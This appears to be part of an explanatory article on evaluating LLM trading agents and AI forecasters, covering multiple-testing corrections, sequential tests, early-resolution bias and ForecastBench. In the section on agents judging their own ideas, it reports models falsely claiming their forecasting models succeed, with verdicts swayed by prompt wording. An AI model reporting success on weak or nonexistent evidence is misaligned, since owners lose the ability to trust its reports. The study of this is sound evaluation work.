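In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 18 studies they selected themselves. Ten used real prices and gave full dates, and in eight of those the longest continuous test was shorter than 365 days. Xu and colleagues found no study that corrected for multiple tries.

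### The best of many tries

The median Sharpe ratio in the 13 papers was 2.0. Over a 12-month test, that is also roughly what to expect from the best of 25 independent strategies with no skill. Trying more strategies raises the best result further:

| Skill-less strategies tried | Expected t-statistic of the best | Chance that at least one exceeds 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 22% |
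| 25 | 2.0 | 47% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | almost 100% |

An agent that invents and tests strategies in a loop can reach the bottom row of the table in an afternoon. The same thing happens when a developer tries 100 prompts for a purchasing agent on the same quarter's orders and reports the best one.

The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this. It first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N skill-less tries would be expected to reach:

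SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. The second step asks how convincingly the chosen strategy beats that figure:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The denominator adjusts for returns that aren't normally distributed, using their skewness (γ₃) and the frequency of extreme values (γ₄). Despite its name, the result is a probability, and researchers usually require it to be at least 0.95.

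In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio above 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, to count as better than luck, and none came close. The threshold was this high because the test followed 545 tries and covered only 139 days.

Gencay built a system that records every strategy an agent tests, so that N doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, brought the total to 102 tries. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, against 1.15 for holding the shares. As a single planned test, this would have passed easily. But the bar for 102 tries was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86 was too low to pass. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had not seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It gained 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding the shares.

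But failing the test doesn't prove that a strategy is worthless. Gencay repeated a smaller search five times, and all five winning strategies made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. None passed, because four years of data is too little to confirm ratios of that size.

The correction also can't detect cheating, because it only tests whether luck could explain a result. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, a perfect score. The strategy did even better in the later period, since the leak was still there. An evaluator has to prevent leaks separately, for example by making future data unavailable to the program that runs the strategies.

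The number of tries depends on what the developer is choosing between. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 combinations, and five runs of each make 60 runs. A developer who picks the combination with the best average has chosen among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run has chosen among all 60. Near-identical prompts count as fewer tries than independent ones, but the number of prompts alone doesn't determine how many fewer.

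The evaluator's own choices also count. Barton and colleagues would expect chance alone to produce a positive result for one of 35 overlapping definitions, so they now either fix the definition in advance or report all 35. Fixing a single test in advance lowers the threshold SR₀ to zero, so pre-registration is an easy way to make a short record more informative.

### When the agent is also the judge

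Owners may ask an agent to judge whether its own idea works. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) measured how reliable these judgments are. Each agent received a sample of 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors. It could build a forecasting model and then had to say whether the model would beat the historical average on later data. In 110 of the samples, no predictor was related to the returns. In another 80, one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns.

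| | Reported success, no real predictor | Reported success, weak real predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Standard regression test | 8% | 56% |

The standard test checks each predictor and adjusts for the number of checks. Opus and Terra detected the real predictor more often than the test did, but they also reported a nonexistent one much more often. Liu therefore loosened the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. None of the three commercial models then clearly outperformed it, and Qwen was clearly worse. The simulation may understate what agents can do, because it contained at most one simple predictor, which the standard test examines directly.

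The agents had not broken any rule, since Liu hadn't told them how much evidence to require. In a second experiment, Liu told them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried. The false positive rate fell to 3% for Opus, 0% for Sol and 1% for Terra. The detection rate also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. Under the same instruction, Opus was therefore still reasonably good at finding weak predictors, while Sol was almost useless.

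The verdicts also depended on other wording. When told that earlier research pointed to a real effect, Opus reported success in 61% of a separate set of samples. When told that an effect was very unlikely, it reported success in 32% of the same samples. An evaluator can avoid this problem by letting the agent propose a model and then applying a fixed test to data the agent hasn't seen. Liu tried this, and false positives stayed at or below 5%. But the test detected only 25% to 28% of the real predictors, so much of the agents' apparent ability to find weak effects had come from accepting weak evidence.

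### Getting more from the same months

The most effective way to gain power is often to give two agents the same cases. Suppose each agent's monthly result has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two results have a correlation of r because both agents face the same customers and prices. Then:

variance of the difference = 2 × 10² × (1 − r)

If the agents work in unrelated months, r is 0 and the variance is 200. If they work on the same cases and r is 0.8, the variance is 40, so the comparison needs only a fifth as many months. Pairing helps less when the agents behave very differently, because their results are then less correlated.

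Repeated runs, or *seeds*, average out the part of the noise that comes from the model's own randomness. The 5.2-point average gap between runs in Wang's benchmark implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the results are normally distributed. A ranking based on one run of each model would mostly reflect chance. To detect a true difference of 3 points between two models on that stretch of history, an evaluator would need about 37 runs of each.

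Running more seeds doesn't correct for having chosen the best of many prompts, and it doesn't replace testing on other periods. As Xu and colleagues put it, "Additional reruns do not create independent market histories." Once an evaluator has run enough seeds to make the effect of the model's randomness small, the rest of the budget should go to testing different periods, because FORESIGHT-9 suggests that rankings may not carry over from one period to another.

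A shorter window also helps if the effect arrives early. Suppose a decision has its whole effect within one month, and noise is independent from month to month. A 12-month window then contains the same effect as a one-month window but √12 (about 3.5) times as much noise, so the evaluator needs 12 times as many decisions. Shortening the window doesn't work for slow effects such as the tomato wholesaler's lost orders, which a two-week window would miss entirely.

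### Tests that allow constant checking

Owners rarely wait 16 years, or even one, before checking the results, and repeated checks invalidate an ordinary significance test. If an agent has no advantage and its owner applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced dates, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

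*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this by measuring evidence as winnings in a betting game. The evaluator starts with $1 and each week bets, say, 20% of the current total that the agent will beat its baseline. The total grows by 20% after a win and shrinks by 20% after a loss. If the agent wins only half the time, the expected total never rises above $1. The chance that the total ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a result called *Ville's inequality*. The evaluator can therefore check every week and stop as soon as the total reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

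This freedom makes the comparison take longer. If the agent really wins 60% of weeks, the money has an even chance of reaching $20 within about 120 weeks. An ordinary one-sided test on a single date fixed in advance has an even chance of success after about 70 weeks. The 20% stake is also ideal for a 60% win rate, which the evaluator wouldn't know beforehand.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) extends the method to Brier scores. It produces a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously, so an evaluator can check the results after every forecast. Its example compares probabilities for 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from Las Vegas bookmakers.

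*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses such bets to control agents that search for investment factors, which are rules for ranking shares. The agent can propose any number of factors and see every verdict, but it can't change the test, which counts only returns from after the proposal. The threshold for acceptance also accounts for the number of proposals, because an agent that keeps resubmitting will eventually pass by luck. In a simulated market, this test accepted no false factors, while three looser tests accepted between 0.26 and 0.85 false factors per proposal.

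On ten years of Chinese share data, the strict test accepted about 12 factors per run that later fell short of a useful return. The looser tests accepted 37 to 78 such factors when a language model proposed them. Some of the 12 had a small advantage, so accepting them wasn't an error under the test's guarantee, which is only that few accepted factors have no advantage at all. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no information about later returns, which may be false when a language model is tested on historical data.

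The test took about 500 trading days, or two years, to accept a good factor, and the resulting portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than one that accepted factors without the test. Testing once after 500 days, with a correction for the number of proposals, produced a better portfolio but was four times less accurate at rejecting weak factors when many of the advantages were small.

An evaluator who bets on long-run outcomes has to set each stake before any of the result is visible. If the windows overlap, most of the next bet's days have already passed by the time one bet settles. The evaluator should therefore bet on each day's results or use windows that don't overlap. Non-overlapping windows of 60 trading days allow only about four bets a year.

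## Scoring forecasts that take years to resolve

An evaluator can score an agent's probability forecasts by averaging the Brier scores for all the questions that have resolved. When questions stay open for years, this average can rank a bad forecaster above a good one, because the questions that resolve first aren't a random sample of the questions asked.

### Early answers are mostly yes

The question "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve in 2027 only as yes, because it can't resolve as no until the deadline. Suppose 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening within five years, with that chance spread evenly over the period. One forecaster correctly gives every event a 20% chance, and another gives every event 90%.

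| | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Brier score of "20%" | Brier score of "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Just before the deadline | 20 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| After the deadline | 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Lower scores are better, so the worse forecaster leads by a wide margin for five years. The bias doesn't shrink as more questions resolve, and it disappears only on the last day, when 80 questions resolve as no. Questions such as "Will the minister stay in office until 2030?" have the opposite bias because they can resolve early only as no.

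A steady supply of new questions reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If a website posts 100 such questions at the start of every year, after five years 60 have resolved yes and 80 no, so the events seem to happen 43% of the time instead of 20%. A forecaster who says 43% every time scores 0.245, which is better than the 0.297 scored by the forecaster with the right probabilities.

### What the repairs cost

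The safest fix is to group questions into cohorts by deadline and score each cohort only after its deadline passes, even if some of its questions resolve earlier. But with five-year questions, the owner of an AI agent would get the first score long after replacing the model.

Cohort scoring is practical for short horizons. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them all in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) averages only the forecasts that have resolved so far. In August it showed one hit in five, with seven forecasts still open. Forecasts that something will happen very soon have early deadlines, so their misses are counted first.

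An evaluator can get results sooner by treating each interim date as its own question. The forecaster gives a probability for the end of each year instead of a single one for 2030. In the example, the correct probability for the first year is 4%. If the second forecaster spreads the 90% evenly over the years, their first-year probability is 18%. After a year, all 100 first-year questions have resolved, 96 of them as no. The better forecaster is now ahead, with a score of 0.038 against the second forecaster's 0.058.

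However, first-year questions contain less information. Suppose the second forecaster had said 30% over five years, or 6% for the first year. To expect a t-statistic of 2 for the difference between the two forecasters' scores, an evaluator would need 256 independent questions scored after five years, but about 1,500 scored after one year. Interim scoring also can't detect a forecaster who is right about next year but wrong about later years.

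The evaluator can also use a market price as a provisional outcome. If p is the forecast, q is the true probability, and the later price is right on average, then:

expected score against the later price = (p − q)² + variance of the price

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so an honest estimate still gets the best expected score. This works only if the price is recorded after the forecast is made, because a forecaster who can see the price used for scoring can copy it and get a perfect score of zero. The price may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the event. At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in five years is worth about 82 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on it.

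### Forecasters who joined at different times

Even without early-resolution bias, a newcomer's average score isn't comparable with a veteran's. Suppose a forecaster who joined four years ago scores 0.08 on month-ahead questions and 0.20 on three-year questions, and has answered equal numbers of each, for an average of 0.14. A forecaster who joined this spring scores 0.10, all from month-ahead questions, because none of the longer ones has resolved. The newcomer has the better (lower) average despite doing worse on month-ahead questions, the only kind both have completed.

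Questions at the same horizon also differ in difficulty. If an event has a probability of b, a forecaster who predicts b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance but 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10. The average therefore rewards skill on uncertain questions much more than skill on rare events, which may be the ones the owner cares about.

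### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half come from templates filled in from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains how the market half works:

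adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. *Beyond Brier* points out that this subtraction doesn't change the ranking if everyone answers the same questions. It matters when forecasters answer different ones.

Without a suitable price, an evaluator can estimate difficulty from the forecasters' own scores:

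score = forecaster's skill + question's difficulty + noise

ForecastBench uses this model for market questions on a second leaderboard. The model can compare two forecasters only if a chain of shared questions connects them, either directly or through other forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters and the newest AI systems have no questions in common, so they can be compared only through other forecasters.

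The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Their median forecasts scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench then converts this to an index from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions on the benchmark. Between April and August, newer questions raised C by 37%, to 0.0769. This lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Comparing an April index with an August one therefore doesn't show who improved.

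The adjustment doesn't remove early-resolution bias either. Suppose the market correctly gives each event a 20% chance and a forecaster says 90%. On the questions that resolve early as yes, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.64 = −0.63, which looks very good because lower is better. Once the whole cohort has resolved, it is 0.65 − 0.16 = +0.49. A third of the superforecasters' market questions were still open after two years, so their score could still move in either direction, depending on whether they had given higher or lower probabilities than the market.

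### Have AI systems caught up?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. On 11 August, Cassi's system had a market index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters'.

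Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score in the comparison dates from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute gives the same caveat and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that new systems arrive every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

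Metaculus avoids these problems by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% interval of about plus or minus six points. The professionals' 20-point lead from the second quarter of 2025 is therefore gone, though either team could still have a modest lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

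A system can match people who saw a market price without improving on that price. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before the due date. Dominus calculates that a system that submitted this price as its forecast would have an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test is a little harsh because it uses the price on the due date, which wasn't in the forecasters' instructions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each would have done significantly better than it if tested alone.

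These standings mostly reflect short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, forecasts begin to resolve after 14 days, and a system enters the main leaderboard after 50 days. By day 50, a forecast of whether an event will happen within five years will have resolved only if the event has already happened.

### Tests on questions with known answers

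Developers who don't want to wait often run a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. If a question resolved before its deadline, that can reveal the answer. For example, if a question about civil war "before 2036" already has an answer in 2024, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved before their stated deadlines, and that at least 10% in another dataset were trivial for the same reason.

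Search tools cause subtler leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Even if every page is old, a ranking learned from later data can show a forecaster which topics will matter. A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff.

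Small leaks of answers matter in a backtest because the leads between forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which a system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, where lower is better. Leaks affected 1.65% of the system's search results. A system that learned the answers to 3% of the questions would improve its average by about 0.003, which is the whole lead. Since each question can involve many searches, leaks in 1.65% of results could affect more than 3% of questions.

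Some other faults that Paleka and colleagues list also affect live tests. Questions from prediction markets overrepresent American politics, sport and cryptocurrency, so good scores may not carry over to a business's questions. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, and a useless forecast can score better on it than an informative one. If 100 cardinals are candidates for pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% each to five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest is less well calibrated but more informative. The second forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

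A leaderboard can also reward forecasters who gamble on an event that affects many questions. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who treats one party's victory as certain scores 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. But if ten honest forecasters compete with two gamblers who back different parties, one of the gamblers always finishes first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that one election can't decide all the results.

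### Human forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Very few studies have scored forecasts decades after they were made. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Other questions concerned changes in national borders. The last deadlines passed in 2022, so the researchers could score complete cohorts.

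Tetlock and colleagues chose events that were rare but not negligible, with changes occurring in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They used only exercises with at least 25 forecasters who each made at least 25 forecasts. A forecaster counted as an expert if they had a postgraduate education in a relevant field and saw the topic as central to their profession.

Experts beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on the topics where expertise hadn't helped in the short run. This is evidence that some forecasts decades ahead have value, but it depends on a few historical outcomes. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war. They also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for forecasters to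 think.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and that even a precise forecast can become impossible to score during the wait if an agency stops collecting the statistic it depends on.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about even longer periods. Hadshar (2023) describes the design in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks, in four stages that included discussion among participants. Many questions run to the end of the century, but the organisers also included some with early deadlines.

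When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's early questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Accuracy on the early questions had no clear relationship with forecasters' estimates of long-run risk, so the results couldn't settle the tournament's main disagreement, over how likely a catastrophe is by 2100.

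### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

A larger set of AI forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them in October. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His examples include:

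| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
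| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In five of the six rows, the forecast date hadn't arrived when Todd wrote. A record test score can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong early, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until its deadline. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high, but nobody can confirm that before the year ends. If a panel made 20 forecasts for December and outcomes had already passed six of them, an evaluator who counted only those six would conclude that the panel's forecasts are always too low.

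The early misses are final, however. The FrontierMath score can't end the year at 32%, whatever happens in December. Resolving forecasts early can therefore exaggerate how many were too low, but not how wrong these ones were. Todd also includes some forecasts that held up, such as the common expectation that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and two were much too slow.

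Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 points too low. These errors are in the same direction as Todd's but much smaller, and early resolution can't explain them because every question had the same deadline.

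Some forecasts were too slow, but *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of unusually fast progress, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% even before the revision, and taking their median would have given 84%.

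Shared causes weaken Todd's evidence more than early resolution does. Test scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when models improve faster than expected. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Many of his misses therefore reflect one misjudgement. Six such results with an average correlation of 0.7 would carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

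The ranking of the groups has the same weakness. In a period of fast progress, people who generally expect more from AI will do best, even if they know no more than the others. A slowdown would have put the superforecasters ahead. But the 2022 tournament covered an earlier period, and its forecasters also underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, sees the same error every year, and reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Repeated misses in separate periods are better evidence of a lasting bias than many misses in one period, though they don't show that the bias will continue.

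### Checking forecasts before the answers arrive

Some mistakes are visible immediately. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. Both can't be right, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. Changing both answers to 25% would improve the total Brier score whether the event happens by 2030, between 2030 and 2035, or not at all:

| Event happens | Total score of 30% and 20% | Total score of 25% and 25% |
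|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Between 2030 and 2035 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Not by 2035 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar check for risks that accumulate. If an event has a constant probability f each year and the years are independent, the probability over T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk gives 63.4% over a century. Someone who adds the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%.

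A group's forecasts can also fail a check before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the results of future AI tests. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Carlini could therefore show, two years before the deadline, that the group was overconfident.

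Passing these checks is much weaker evidence. A forecaster can give every event and its opposite a 50% chance without contradicting themselves on those pairs or knowing anything about the events. Tetlock and colleagues add that two errors can cancel out. A forecaster who overestimates the five-year risk may be closer to the truth at 25 years because they fail to raise their estimate enough.

An evaluator can rank forecasters sooner by comparing them with one another. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend, when resources allow, starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. For questions that take years, a *proxy score* replaces the outcome with the group's combined forecast. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups chosen this way, or even single forecasters, could later come close to the accuracy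 of much larger crowds. Asking people to predict what others will say also worked and gives them a reason to answer honestly. An evaluator can also give forecasters the hour-long test from *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which explains 75% of the variation in their accuracy.

Proxy scores fail when the whole group is wrong, because they penalise anyone who sees a change coming before the others do. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster had given AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 and another had given it 2%. The first would have scored 0.14 and the second almost zero against the superforecasters' 2.3%, where lower is better, but they would have scored 0.36 and 0.96 against the actual outcome. Scoring against the group's view a year or two later would reduce the problem only if the group had learned from new evidence by then.
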